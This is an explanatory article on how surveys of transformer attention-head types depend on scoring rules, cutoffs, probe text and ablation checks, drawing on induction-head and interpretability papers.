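# How Reliable Are Surveys of Attention Head Types? Cutoffs, Causal Checks and Unclassified Heads

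## What does a survey of attention heads count?

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. A transformer is a stack of layers. The two main parts of each layer are a multi-layer perceptron, which processes information within each token's position, and attention, which moves information between positions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) starts from this division. The attention part consists of several attention heads running in parallel, each of which carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. A small model may have 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers, and a large one has thousands.

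Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, have found that some attention heads follow simple rules. For example, one head attends almost entirely to the token just before the current one. Researchers named types of head after these rules and then automated the labeling. In a survey, they run a set of detectors (a detector suite) over every head in a model and report how many heads fall under each type, usually as a percentage. That percentage depends on the model, the text the researchers fed in, the scoring rule, and the score a head needs to get a label.

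### What a head does

At each position a head distributes weights over the tokens available to it, which are the current token and everything before it. The weights sum to 1, and they form the head's attention pattern. To compute them, the head derives a query vector $q_i$ from the current position $i$ and a key vector $k_j$ from each available position $j$, and sets

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

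where $d$ is the dimension of the head and softmax converts raw scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then takes a third vector, the value $v_j$, from each position, adds the values up in proportion to the weights, and passes the sum through an output matrix into the model's running state.

The first half of this computation, the QK (query and key) circuit, determines where the head attends. The second half, the OV (output and value) circuit, determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. Anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it, whereas the value vector is a dense list of numbers that need not correspond to anything a person could name. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) uses this contrast to motivate a redesigned attention layer. The contrast is also a large part of why detectors mostly score attention patterns. As a result, two heads with the same pattern,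 and so the same label, may write quite different things.

### The standard types

In this example, a model reads the sequence A B C A B C with a marker for the beginning of the text in front, as many models expect. The marker is at position 0 and the letters are at positions 1 to 6. From position 5, the second B, a previous-token head attends to position 4, the A before it. A duplicate-token head attends to position 2, where B occurred earlier. An induction head attends to position 3, the C that followed the earlier B. A first-token head attends to position 0 whatever the letters are. Researchers often call this behaviour an attention sink.

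The induction head is the most interesting of these because it lets a model continue a pattern that has appeared only once. If A B appeared earlier and the current token is A, the head raises the probability of B. A single head working from the bare tokens cannot do this, because its attention to a position depends on the contents of that position and the current one, and the first B contains no record that an A came before it. The standard account therefore uses two heads. A previous-token head in an earlier layer writes into each position which token preceded it, and the induction head, in a later layer, matches the current token against that record.

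### Where the induction detector came from

The name "induction head" dates from 2021. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gave it a definition that could be measured in large models. The Anthropic team wanted to show that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict later tokens of a text better than earlier ones. Analysing weights directly was too hard in big models, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that would come next if the earlier pattern repeated (prefix matching), and its output must raise the model's score for whichever token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random because on ordinary prose a head might attend to a word merely because that word often comes next.

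To measure prefix matching, they drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated them four times, and put a start marker in front. They then ran the model and averaged the attention that each token paid to the induction targets in earlier repeats. For copying, they measured how far a head raises the score of the token it attends to, compared with all the tokens in the sample. Each score is an average over ten sequences. In small attention-only models, the scores agreed well with quantities the team computed from the weights, which is some reason to trust the scores in those models.

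Olsson and colleagues' paper misdescribes the tokens an induction head should attend to, so a detector built literally from its wording would score the wrong cells of the attention pattern. It describes the targets as "tokens that preceded the same token in earlier repeats", which on A B C A B C would make the second B attend to the first A. The formal definition and the list of scored properties contain the same error. The second B should attend to the first C, according to both the paper's rule for induction heads (A B followed later by A leads to B) and its explanation of the definition, that the head attends to the token induction predicts will come next. A correction dated September 2022 seems to have introduced the error.

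Comments printed with the paper include an early test of how well the type descriptions fit. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions and measured how much of the performance lost by removing each head was recovered. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% for the previous-token head. A simple induction rule, with some attention to the first token built in, recovered about 65% for the induction head, and allowing for two-token matches added another 10%. Even in these small models, "induction head" was therefore a less exact description than "previous-token head".

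### From probe text to percentage

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, surveyed models from 51 million to 7 billion parameters with a procedure fairly typical of current practice. Xu generated 2,000 probe sequences of 256 tokens, each made of filler, a random pair A B, more filler, and a second A at the end. Xu then ran the model on them and recorded where each head attended from the position of interest, here the last A.

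Xu then scores every head on each of six types: the four above, plus self heads (which attend to the current token) and local heads (which attend to tokens two to five places back). The score, selectivity, is the head's attention to the type's target tokens divided by its attention to a typical other token. Xu's printed formula uses $1/(T-k)$ as the denominator, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of targets. On 256 tokens that formula cannot give more than 255, yet Xu reports a previous-token head with a selectivity of 27,776. The reported figures presumably divide by the head's actual attention to other tokens, which can be close to zero.

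A cutoff then turns the score into a label. Xu labeled each head with the type on which it scored highest if that score exceeded 30, and left it unclassified otherwise. Some cutoff is unavoidable because such scores form a continuum, as Olsson and colleagues had already noted of their own measurements.

Xu ranked the 144 heads of a model with the GPT-2 design by how varied their outputs were over the course of training, then examined the top 30. Fourteen were self heads, nine were previous-token heads, five were induction heads, and two stayed unclassified. Xu reports the 28 labelled heads both as 93% of the 30 and as 19.4% of the 144. In the second percentage, the other 114 heads count as unclassified, although they were not screened in this count.

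Unlike the labels, the ranking by varied outputs depends partly on the OV circuit, because a head's output is built from its value vectors. Xu's induction label is based only on attention, so it corresponds to the prefix-matching half of the 2022 definition. This shortcut is reasonable, because Olsson and colleagues found that heads with high prefix-matching scores tended to have positive copying scores too, but the count would still include a head that attends like an induction head and copies nothing.

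### Scoring one head by hand

Here is an invented head on the sequence A B C A B C, again with the marker at position 0. Only the second copy has induction targets. Suppose that from positions 0 to 3 the head puts all its attention on the marker, and that from the second copy it attends like this:

| Current token | Induction target | Attention on target | On the marker | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
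| second A (4) | first B (2) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| second B (5) | first C (3) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| second C (6) | second A (4) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The average over the three target cells, in the style of the 2022 detector, is (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.60.

A widely available alternative is the head detector in TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting language models. It compares a head's whole attention pattern with an ideal one, a table with a 1 in each target cell and 0 elsewhere. According to the documentation, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module*, the default score, "mul", is the fraction of the head's attention that falls on the target cells. The other score, "abs", is 1 minus the average gap between the two tables, so a perfect match scores 1.

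For the invented head, "mul" gives 1.8 / 7 = 0.26. The 7 is the total attention in the table, one unit for each of seven positions, including the four that have no target. Even a perfect induction head could score only 3/7, or 0.43, on this text. Under "abs" the invented head scores 0.09. Its score on the same text is therefore 0.60, 0.26 or 0.09 depending on the rule, and with a cutoff of 0.3 it would be labeled an induction head only under the first.

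The documentation recommends "mul" for quick exploration and "abs" for precise work, which suggests that the two might order heads differently. With default settings they cannot. Write $n$ for the number of tokens, $K$ for the number of target cells and $S$ for the attention that lands on them. The "mul" score is $S/n$. The gaps add up to $K - S$ on the target cells and $n - S$ on the rest, so

$$\text{abs} = 1 - \frac{(K - S) + (n - S)}{n} = 2\,\frac{S}{n} - \frac{K}{n} = 2\,\text{mul} - \frac{K}{n}.$$

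For a given text, $K/n$ is the same for every head, so the two rankings match except for ties, which occur because "abs" is rounded to three decimals.

The detector's options can make the rules disagree. One option excludes the first token, where many heads place most of their attention. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) handles this exclusion differently under each rule. Suppose two more invented heads, M and N, both attend only to the marker during the first copy. In the second copy, M puts 0.8 of its attention on the marker and 0.2 on the induction target, while N puts 0.9 on the target and 0.1 on some other letter.

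| Rule | Head M | Head N |
|---|---|---|
| "mul", default | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| "abs", default | −0.26 | 0.34 |
| "mul", marker excluded | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| "abs", marker excluded | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Excluding the marker also removes M's attention to it from the total that "mul" uses. The little attention that remains is all on the target, so M gets a perfect score. Under "abs", M's target cells are still 0.8 short of the ideal, so N stays ahead. A survey that ranked heads by "mul" with this option on would put M, which is mostly a first-token head, at the top of its induction list. Excluding the current token can have the same effect. So can an ideal pattern with fractional values, such as 0.2 on one token and 0.8 on another, which "abs" can match but "mul" cannot distinguish from an even split.

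The code also ignores the chosen rule and the exclusions when a user passes a list of texts to average over, along with the name of a built-in type. The function calls itself on each text without passing those settings on, so a user who asked for "abs" with the marker excluded gets "mul" with the marker included, without a warning. Two surveys that cite the same tool may therefore have used different measures.

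### Removing a head

A high score shows where a head attends, but not whether the model relies on it. Researchers test this by ablation, which means removing the head's output, or replacing it with an average or with its output on other text, and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Olsson and colleagues set one head's output to zero at a time, more than 50,000 times in all, and recorded the change in prediction error. They distinguished a full ablation, which affects everything downstream, from a version that freezes the attention patterns of later heads, so that only the information those heads carry can change. They estimated that the compute needed to ablate every head grows faster than the size of the model, and they ran ablations only on their small models. This compute requirement is one reason surveys rely on attention scores. Researchers also need to compare the effect of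 ablating a head with the effect of ablating others, since removing almost anything may do some harm.

### Three fractions

A survey of attention heads measures three quantities. Prevalence is the fraction of all heads in the model that have a given label. The pass rate is the fraction of heads with that label that pass a causal check, such as ablation. If the researchers checked only some of those heads, the pass rate is the fraction of the checked heads that passed. Coverage is the fraction of all heads in the model that have at least one label.

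Suppose, purely as an invented illustration, that researchers run four detectors over a 144-head model and then ablate every head that receives a label.

| Type | Labelled heads | Prevalence | Heads that pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 12 | 8.3% | 9 | 75% |
| Duplicate-token | 6 | 4.2% | 3 | 50% |
| Induction | 8 | 5.6% | 5 | 63% |
| First-token | 40 | 27.8% | 10 | 25% |

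Suppose that six heads have two labels each. The 66 labels then cover 60 different heads, so coverage is 60/144, or 41.7%, and 84 heads are unclassified. Adding up the prevalence column would give 45.8%, which overstates coverage because it counts those six heads twice. Of the 144 heads, 8 have the induction label, and 5 of those, or 3.5% of all heads, also pass the ablation test.

If the same researchers add a fifth detector, for self heads, and it labels 20 of the 84 unclassified heads, coverage rises to 80/144, or 55.6%, although the model is unchanged. The prevalence of induction heads stays at 5.6% unless the researchers also adopt Xu's rule that each head keeps only its highest-scoring type. Under that rule, some of the eight induction heads may be relabeled as self heads, which would lower the induction figure.

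## How does a cutoff create or erase a head type?

Suppose a researcher has fixed the model, the text and the scoring rule, so that every head $h$ has a score $s_h$ for some type. The number of heads that receive the label is then

$$N(\tau) = \#\{h : s_h \ge \tau\},$$

where $\tau$ is the cutoff. Raising the cutoff can only lower the count, and the prevalence with it. If the scores fall into two clumps with a wide gap between them, every cutoff inside the gap gives the same count. If the scores thin out gradually, the count depends on where the researcher draws the line, and a high enough line removes the type from the model.

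Scores in Xu (2026), *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, show how a cutoff can create or erase a head type. The paper covers three models that use about a billion parameters for each token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in total. The test sentences have the form "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". A name-mover head attends from the last word to the name that should come next, here Mary. Xu's score divides a head's attention to Mary by its attention to whichever mention of John it attends to more.

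| Model | Five highest name-mover scores |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 19.93, 9.09, 7.25, 5.66, 4.66 |
| OLMo 1B | 4.25, 3.75, 2.78, 2.33, 2.25 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 7.66, 4.88, 2.33, 2.20, 2.17 |

With a cutoff of 4.5, Pythia 1B has at least five name-mover heads, OLMoE has two and OLMo 1B has none. With a cutoff of 2, all three models have at least five. Xu counted the five highest-scoring heads in each model as name movers, which guarantees that every model has some, even though OLMo 1B's best head scores lower than Pythia 1B's fifth.

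### Kinds of cutoff

In the table below, $a_h$ is a head's average attention to the type's target, $b_h$ is its attention to a typical other token, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of its score across $n$ texts.

| Cutoff | A head gets the label if | What the researcher assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention value | $a_h \ge c$ | A given share of attention means the same on short and long texts |
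| Selectivity ratio | $a_h / b_h \ge r$ | A given multiple of the baseline means the same on short and long texts |
| Top-k | its score is among the $k$ highest | Every model has $k$ heads of the type |
| Noise floor | $s_h$ exceeds the 99th percentile of scores for random targets | Random targets show how a head without the behaviour would score |
| Hypothesis test | $\bar{s}_h > \tau + 1.645\,\sigma_h/\sqrt{n}$ | The average over texts describes the head |

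Researchers often combine these cutoffs. Xu's rule for S-Inhibition heads, which attend to the repeated name (John) and make the model less likely to predict it, uses three. The head must attend to John at least twice as much as to Mary, put at least 0.1 of its attention on John, and then be among the five heads that attend to John most.

A top-k rule fixes a head type's prevalence in advance. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, used one on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. They started from the labels in a 2023 study and found that previous-token and induction heads were much more numerous than duplicate-token heads. They therefore also labelled any unlabelled head that ranked in the top 10 on the previous-token or induction score. Ten heads are 6.9% of 144, and the same rule would give 2.6% in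 a model with 384 heads, so the percentage depends only on the cutoff and the number of heads. This is not a problem in their paper, because they wanted examples of each type to compare and made no claim about how common the types are.

Cutting at a quantile (say, the top 10% of scores) has the same effect. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares many ways of scoring heads for inactivity and sets cutoffs by quantile, so each score labels about the same number of heads at a given quantile. But the scores label different heads. One score is a head's average attention to the first token. The score that overlaps with it most divides this average by the average for the other heads in the layer, and only 61% of the heads it labels are also labelled by the first score. For every other score, the figure is below 19%. Two surveys could therefore report the same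 prevalence while labelling mostly different heads.

A noise floor is a cutoff estimated from the model itself. Xu recomputed each model's induction selectivity with a randomly chosen ordinary token in place of the induction target, repeated this 500 times, and took the 99th percentile as the floor. In every model the floor was below 2×. On a 256-token text, a selectivity of 2× means a head puts roughly 0.8% of its attention on the target, compared with 0.4% for a head that attends evenly to every token. A head above the floor has a detectable preference for the induction target, but it may put nearly all its attention elsewhere. In Pythia 410M, about 18% of heads clear the floor and 2.9% reach the 50× that Xu requires of an induction head. Because the floor is the 99th percentile, about four of the model's 384 heads would clear it even if all of them behaved like the random draws.

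Xu also proposes a 2× cutoff as a first filter to keep any head worth testing by ablation. One argument for it is that it catches every head with a selectivity of 10× or more, but so does any cutoff below 10×. Xu also reports that the filter keeps 21–38% of heads, which is more than the share that clears the noise floor in some of the same models. Since 2× is above the floor, it cannot pass more heads on the same score, so the two figures presumably rest on different scores.

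### What 30×, 50× and 100× mean

Xu uses a cutoff of 30× selectivity to assign a head its type, 50× to decide which heads belong to a model's induction circuit, and 100× for the previous-token circuit. The share of attention each cutoff represents depends on the baseline. With the printed baseline, $1/(T-k)$ for $T$ tokens and $k$ targets, selectivity cannot exceed 255 on 256 tokens with one target, yet Xu reports a selectivity of 98 million for a previous-token head in Pythia 1B.

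Xu's selectivities appear to use a measured baseline, the average attention that the head gives to other tokens. In a table for Xu's 51-million-parameter model, the baseline varies between 0.003 and 0.004 across heads, whereas the printed formula gives every head the same value on texts of the same length. Two heads in that table put 0.268 and 0.228 of their attention on the target and have selectivities of 95× and 76×, a ratio of 1.25. The printed formula would give a ratio of 0.268/0.228, or 1.18, while a baseline computed from the leftover attention would give (0.268/0.732)/(0.228/0.772), or 1.24. Xu also notes that baseline values early in training were too small for 16-bit arithmetic to represent, but 1/255 is large enough. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), a companion paper, also describes the denominator as a "uniform-other baseline" and does not give the formula.

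With one target and a baseline averaged over all the other tokens,

$$s = \frac{a}{(1-a)/(T-1)} = (T-1)\,\frac{a}{1-a}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{s}{s + T - 1}.$$

Selectivity is therefore the odds of attention landing on the target, multiplied by the number of other tokens. This table gives the attention a head needs on one target token to reach each cutoff, under either baseline.

| Cutoff | Baseline | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
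|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30× | printed | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 30× | measured | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 50× | printed | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 50× | measured | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 100× | printed | impossible | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 100× | measured | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

At 256 tokens, the length Xu used, a head can be assigned a type even if 89% of its attention goes to tokens other than that type's target. Text length matters more than the choice of baseline. With the measured baseline, a head that always puts 0.2 of its attention on the induction target has a selectivity of 16× on 64 tokens, 64× on 256 and 256× on 1,024. Xu's cutoffs would leave it unclassified at 64 tokens but label it an induction head at the two longer lengths. A fixed attention cutoff of 0.15 would label it an induction head at all three.

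The argument for the ratio is that putting a fifth of its attention on a single token is more specific behaviour for a head, and less likely to happen by accident, when there are 1,024 tokens than when there are 64. But a target that gets 5% of a head's attention contributes to the head's output with a weight of 5% however long the text is. The ratio is probably the better guide to whether the head has picked out the target, and the plain attention value to how much it copies from there. A survey could easily report both.

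Selectivity grows without limit as attention approaches 1. The previous-token head with 27,776× selectivity puts 99.1% of its attention on the previous token, and the one with 98 million× puts all but about three millionths there. The second head's baseline would be about $10^{-8}$ per token, which is below the smallest positive number in 16-bit arithmetic (about $6 \times 10^{-8}$). Xu ran models in 16-bit by default, so scores this large probably depend on rounding. This affects averages and rankings more than labels because the scores are far above any cutoff.

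Neither the printed formula nor the descriptions in Xu's papers make clear whether the "other" tokens in the baseline include the first token of the text. If they do, a head with 70% of its attention on the first token needs 16% on the induction target to reach 50×; otherwise it needs only 5%.

### Moving the cutoff

Xu's 50× cutoff came from one model, Pythia 410M. Ablating every head with an induction selectivity of at least 50× reduced the model's accuracy on the induction test to zero. Accuracy here is how often the model's top prediction after the second A is B. Xu applied the same cutoff to the three larger models and later checked it there by trying 2×, 10×, 30×, 50× and 100×. Each cell below gives the number of induction heads and, in brackets, the accuracy after Xu ablated them. A dash marks a count that Xu does not report.

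| Model | All heads | Accuracy before | ≥100× | ≥50× | ≥30× | ≥10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 3.7% | 8 (0.10%) | 11 (0%) | – | – |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 4.05% | – | 3 (0.25%) | 6 (0.05%) | 11 (0%) |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 1.00% | 2 (0.05%) | 3 (0.05%) | – | – |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 4.80% | 3 (about 0.05%) | 4 (0%) | 4 (0%) | – |

Pythia 1B has fewer induction heads than OLMoE at a 50× cutoff but more at 30×. The share of Pythia 1B's heads that count as induction heads rises from 2.3% at 50× to 4.7% at 30× and 8.6% at 10×, where a head needs only about 4% of its attention on the target. A paper that compared the two models at a single cutoff could therefore report that either one has more induction heads, depending on the cutoff.

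Comparisons between types also depend on the cutoff. Xu reports that the previous-token circuit is two to four times the size of the induction circuit, but this compares previous-token heads counted at a 100× cutoff with induction heads counted at 50×. At 50×, Xu finds 13 previous-token heads in Pythia 1B, 11 in OLMo 1B and 12 in OLMoE. With a 50× cutoff for both types, the ratio of previous-token heads to induction heads is between 3 and 4.3.

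The cutoff also determines when a head counts as formed. Xu dates a head's formation to the first saved point in training where its selectivity passes the cutoff, which is 50× for induction heads, 100× for previous-token heads and 30× for first-token heads. Lowering a cutoff can make this date earlier but never later. Xu finds that first-token heads form last. This finding is fairly safe because they have the lowest cutoff, but the order of the other two types is less certain.

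### When does a plateau justify a cutoff?

The same four OLMoE heads pass the cutoff at 30× and at 50×, which Xu calls the strongest sign of a well-separated circuit among the models. Such a plateau is a good reason to trust a count, because no head scores within the range and every cutoff in it gives the same result. The strength of this evidence depends on the width of the gap and the number of heads above it. Xu writes that the plateau runs from 30× to 100×, but the caption of the figure that plots the sweep gives three heads at 100×, so one of the four must score between 50× and 100×.

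Four heads can leave a gap between 30× and 50× by chance, even if OLMoE has no separate group of induction heads. Suppose scores thin out smoothly, with the number of heads above a cutoff proportional to one over the cutoff. Each head above 30× then has a 30/50 chance of also being above 50×, so all four would be above 50× with probability $0.6^4$, or about 13%. A gap from 10× to 50× would be much stronger evidence of a separate group, since each head above 10× would have only a 10/50 chance of also being above 50×.

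OLMo 1B has a different kind of plateau. Accuracy is already at 0.05% after Xu ablates the two heads above 100×, and it stays there when the cutoff drops to 50× and a third head is ablated too. Xu concludes that two very sharp heads carry the model's induction ability. That may be right, and it would mean that ablating two heads is enough to break the behaviour. But the flat result gives no information about the third head, because accuracy is already at the floor and ablating more heads cannot lower it, whatever they do. The count of induction heads in OLMo 1B still depends on the cutoff, with two at 100× and three at 50×.

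In Pythia 1B, the head count and the accuracy level off only when the cutoff is lowered to 10×. Xu calls a 50× cutoff "slightly tight" because it captures only 94% of the effect, and estimates that the full circuit has about six heads.

The 50× cutoff is the one at which accuracy reached zero in Pythia 410M, but the same rule would not give 50× in every model. It gives 10× in Pythia 1B and either 30× or 50× in OLMoE. In OLMo 1B, the result depends on how one treats the last 0.05% of accuracy. Xu's text says that accuracy is at its floor from 100× down, while the figure caption says that it reaches the floor only at 2×. These models got very few of the 2,000 test sequences right even before ablation. A difference of 0.05% is a single sequence, and the step from 8 heads to 11 in Pythia 410M rests on two sequences.

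### A top-30 list that missed the strongest head

Xu arrived at the 11 heads in Pythia 410M after two attempts that used other rules. Xu first ablated the six heads whose outputs varied most over training, the ranking that had worked on a 124-million-parameter model. Accuracy fell only from 3.7% to 2.1%, because most of the six were self heads and previous-token heads. Xu then chose three heads by their attention patterns, including heads for which induction was only the second-highest type, and accuracy fell to 0.85%. Accuracy reached zero only when Xu scored all 384 heads for induction and ablated every one above 50×.

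Only 3 of those 11 heads were in the top 30 when ranked by how much their outputs vary. The other eight include the model's strongest induction head, which has a selectivity of 203× and puts roughly 44% of its attention on the target. A survey limited to the top 30 would not have scored it. Xu's rule, which gives each head its highest-scoring type, found one induction head in the top 30 and still only one when the list was extended to 80. Depending on the rule, Pythia 410M therefore has 1, 8 or 11 induction heads, or 0.3%, 2.1% or 2.9% of its heads. Part of the difference comes from heads that lose the induction label because they attend most to the first token.

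Xu considered whether the early failures meant that induction was weaker in the larger model, or as strong but spread over more heads. The result at 50× led Xu to favour the second explanation. The highest induction selectivity is 203× in Pythia 410M (about 44% of attention) and 681× in the 124-million-parameter model (about 73%). The evidence that the larger model has more induction heads is itself a count at 50×. Xu gives the smaller model's count as six in one place and five in another, but either way induction heads make up a larger share of its heads (4.2% or 3.5%) than of the larger model's (2.9%). Xu did not add up the selectivities of all heads in each model, which would test more directly whether the total had stayed the same.

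### A head that passes on its average

In an older paper, *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) also pointed out that an average score can hide how a head's behaviour varies from one text to the next. They studied BERT, a 2018 language model that reads text in both directions at once, and criticised earlier papers for using a different rule for each head type. By their account, one 2019 study called a head local if it attended most to a neighbouring token in at least 90% of cases, and syntactic if it beat a simple baseline by 10%.

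They replaced these rules with a single score. For each type they defined a "sieve", the set of tokens $S$ that a head of that type should attend to from the current token. The sieve bias is the average attention to tokens in the sieve divided by the average attention to all tokens in the input $I$:

$$\beta = \frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} a_t}{\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t \in I} a_t} = \frac{|I|}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} a_t.$$

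The simplification holds because attention weights sum to 1. With a single target, the simplified formula is the one Xu printed five years later, except with $T$ in place of $T - 1$, and it has the same ceiling. A head that attends evenly to every token scores 1.

Their cutoff was 3, which they explain as three times the attention on tokens outside the sieve. But the formula divides by the average over all tokens, including those in the sieve, so a score of 3 requires more than three times the outside attention. For example, a local head's sieve is the current token and two neighbours on each side. On a 20-token input, the head must put 75% of its attention on those five tokens to score 3, which is nine times as much per token as the rest receive. On an input shorter than 15 tokens, it cannot score 3.

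The ceiling on $\beta$ can also erase a type. A block head attends to tokens in its own sentence, and when that sentence makes up half of the input, $\beta$ cannot exceed 2. By the formula, a cutoff of 3 would leave hardly any block heads in a model that reads pairs of sentences of similar length. Pande and colleagues nevertheless found block heads in all three of their sentence-pair tasks, so their code presumably measured length in some other way, perhaps by counting padding tokens.

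For each head they computed $\beta$ on 1,000 inputs and found that the scores were often skewed and widely spread. One head they show has an average of at least 3, so a plain cutoff would label it, but it fails a significance test. The null hypothesis is that the head's true average is 3 or less, and the head gets the label only if the test rejects this at the 5% level. That amounts to requiring an average above $3 + 1.645\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With 1,000 inputs the margin is only about a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the test removes only heads that are barely above the cutoff.

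This test does little about the skew that motivated it. A head with $\beta = 20$ on a fifth of the inputs and 0.5 on the rest has an average of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 7.8, so it passes at 5.7 standard errors above the cutoff. Yet on most inputs it attends to the sieve less than it would if it spread its attention evenly. The cruder 90% rule from 2019 would reject this head, and so would a test on the median. Xu's cutoffs share the problem, because selectivity uses average attention. A head that puts all its attention on the induction target in 15% of the sequences, and none in the rest, has an average of 0.15 and a selectivity of about 45×, which is enough to be assigned a type.

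Pande and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing 3 as the cutoff. The average sieve bias over all heads, types and inputs was about 2.8, and 3 is the next integer. The test also gave clear results, with only 1.8% of the p-values between 0.05 and 0.95. But the average depends on which types are in the study, so adding a type could move the cutoff for all the others. The clear results come mostly from the sample size. With 1,000 inputs, a p-value falls in that range only if the head's average is within a twentieth of a standard deviation of the cutoff, and few heads would be that close whatever the cutoff was.

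### Showing the whole distribution

The simplest remedy is to publish the scores of all heads, or at least a curve of $N(\tau)$. *Thought Anchors* (2025) partly does this. It looks for "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few sentences in a model's written reasoning. It scores heads by kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far above the rest. The paper plots a histogram of kurtosis across all heads before it turns to the 16 highest, so readers can judge whether 16 is a natural cutoff. Its later results, such as the finding that ablating receiver heads reduces accuracy more than ablating random heads, do not require the model to have exactly 16 receiver heads.

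The other option is to sweep the cutoff, as *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) does. The paper separates heads that help a model recognise which answers are possible (task recognition) from heads that help it work out which answer goes with which input (task learning). It selects the top-scoring heads of each type and varies the share from 1% to 10%, or about 10 to 100 of the 1,024 heads in Llama3-8B. The main result holds across this range. Ablating task-learning heads lowers accuracy and leaves the measure of task recognition largely unchanged, while ablating task-recognition heads lowers both.

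The paper also found that heads further down the ranking keep adding to the effect, and that no small group accounts for most of it. It gives this as a reason to select heads by percentage. The finding is equally a reason to doubt that Llama3-8B has a definite number of task-recognition heads, since the sweep supports the same description of these heads whether they make up 1% or 10% of all heads.

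## Does a label depend on the text the detector is run on?

A head's score depends on the text as well as the scoring rule. A detector can miss a head because the text lacks whatever triggers it, in which case running the same detector on other text is enough to find it. It can also miss a head that does respond, because the detector measures something else, such as attention to a different token. Finding that head requires a new scoring rule. A survey reports the head as unclassified in both cases, so readers cannot tell from its percentages which one occurred.

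### Random tokens and ordinary text

Most induction detectors still run on repeated random tokens, as Olsson and colleagues' did, though researchers choose the tokens differently. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) shows the model a sequence of 1,000 common tokens twice. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) does the same with 50 tokens drawn uniformly from nearly the whole vocabulary. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, shuffle the tokens of a real document to avoid tokens that the model barely saw in training. A uniform draw includes such tokens, and a head's score on them may poorly predict its behavior on normal ones.

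Testing heads on random tokens removes ordinary word patterns, but it also excludes any behaviour that depends on meaning. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies ten "opinion heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which carry an opinion that shares no tokens with the answer it leads to. On 50 repeated random tokens, only seven of the model's 1,024 heads pass both a prefix-matching cutoff and a copying cutoff, and the paper concludes that the opinion heads are not induction heads. This is correct if induction heads are defined as heads that copy arbitrary tokens. But the test cannot show whether the opinion heads do something like induction with opinions, because random tokens contain no opinions.

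Ordinary text has a different weakness, since the pattern that triggers a head may be rare in it. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tested this in GPT-2 small with a score that is not specific to any head type. They averaged how much each head attends from one vocabulary item to another, and used the averages to predict what the head writes in a given context. The score is one minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual outputs, so a head scores high when its average attention predicts its output poorly. They computed the score on web text, and again on web passages shown twice, counting only positions in the second copy.

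On the plain web text, the induction heads scored in the bottom third of the model's 144 heads. On the repeated text, the scores of four of them (L5H1, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10, where L5H1 means head 1 of layer 5) rose by between 0.48 and 0.64, the largest increases of any head. Scores fell for heads that carry information about a token's absolute position, with L2H7 dropping from 0.395 to 0.166. A researcher using this score to find interesting heads would therefore pick different ones depending on the text.

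A common stability check would not detect that a head's label depends on the kind of text. Adler and colleagues split their corpus into two halves and ranked the heads on each. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.999 and shared 18 of their top 20 heads. This agreement shows that they used enough text, but both halves were the same kind of text.

Their score also misses duplicate-token heads, and using other text would probably not help. Attention to earlier copies of the same token is a regular pattern between vocabulary items, so the averages already include it. L0H5 scores only 0.003, although it puts 72% of its attention on earlier copies of the current token when the text is repeated random tokens.

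Xu tested whether heads found on synthetic text matter on real text. In OLMoE, Xu ablated the four induction heads on web text, at positions where the next token had already appeared. The effect on accuracy was 7.5 times that of ablating other heads in the same layers. Xu concludes that the circuit found on synthetic text is the one that does induction on real text. The result is good evidence that these four heads contribute, but it doesn't show whether other heads do too, because Xu selected the four using synthetic text. The positions also include some that don't require induction, since a repeated "the" counts even if the words before it don't match.

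### How much of the text repeats

GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, L5H1 and L5H5. In 2024, interpretability researchers worked out how they differ, using sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of the attention layers. These models split activations into many features, of which few are active at once. The features traced to L5H1 were active mostly where several tokens in a row had appeared before, while those traced to L5H5 needed only one matching token.

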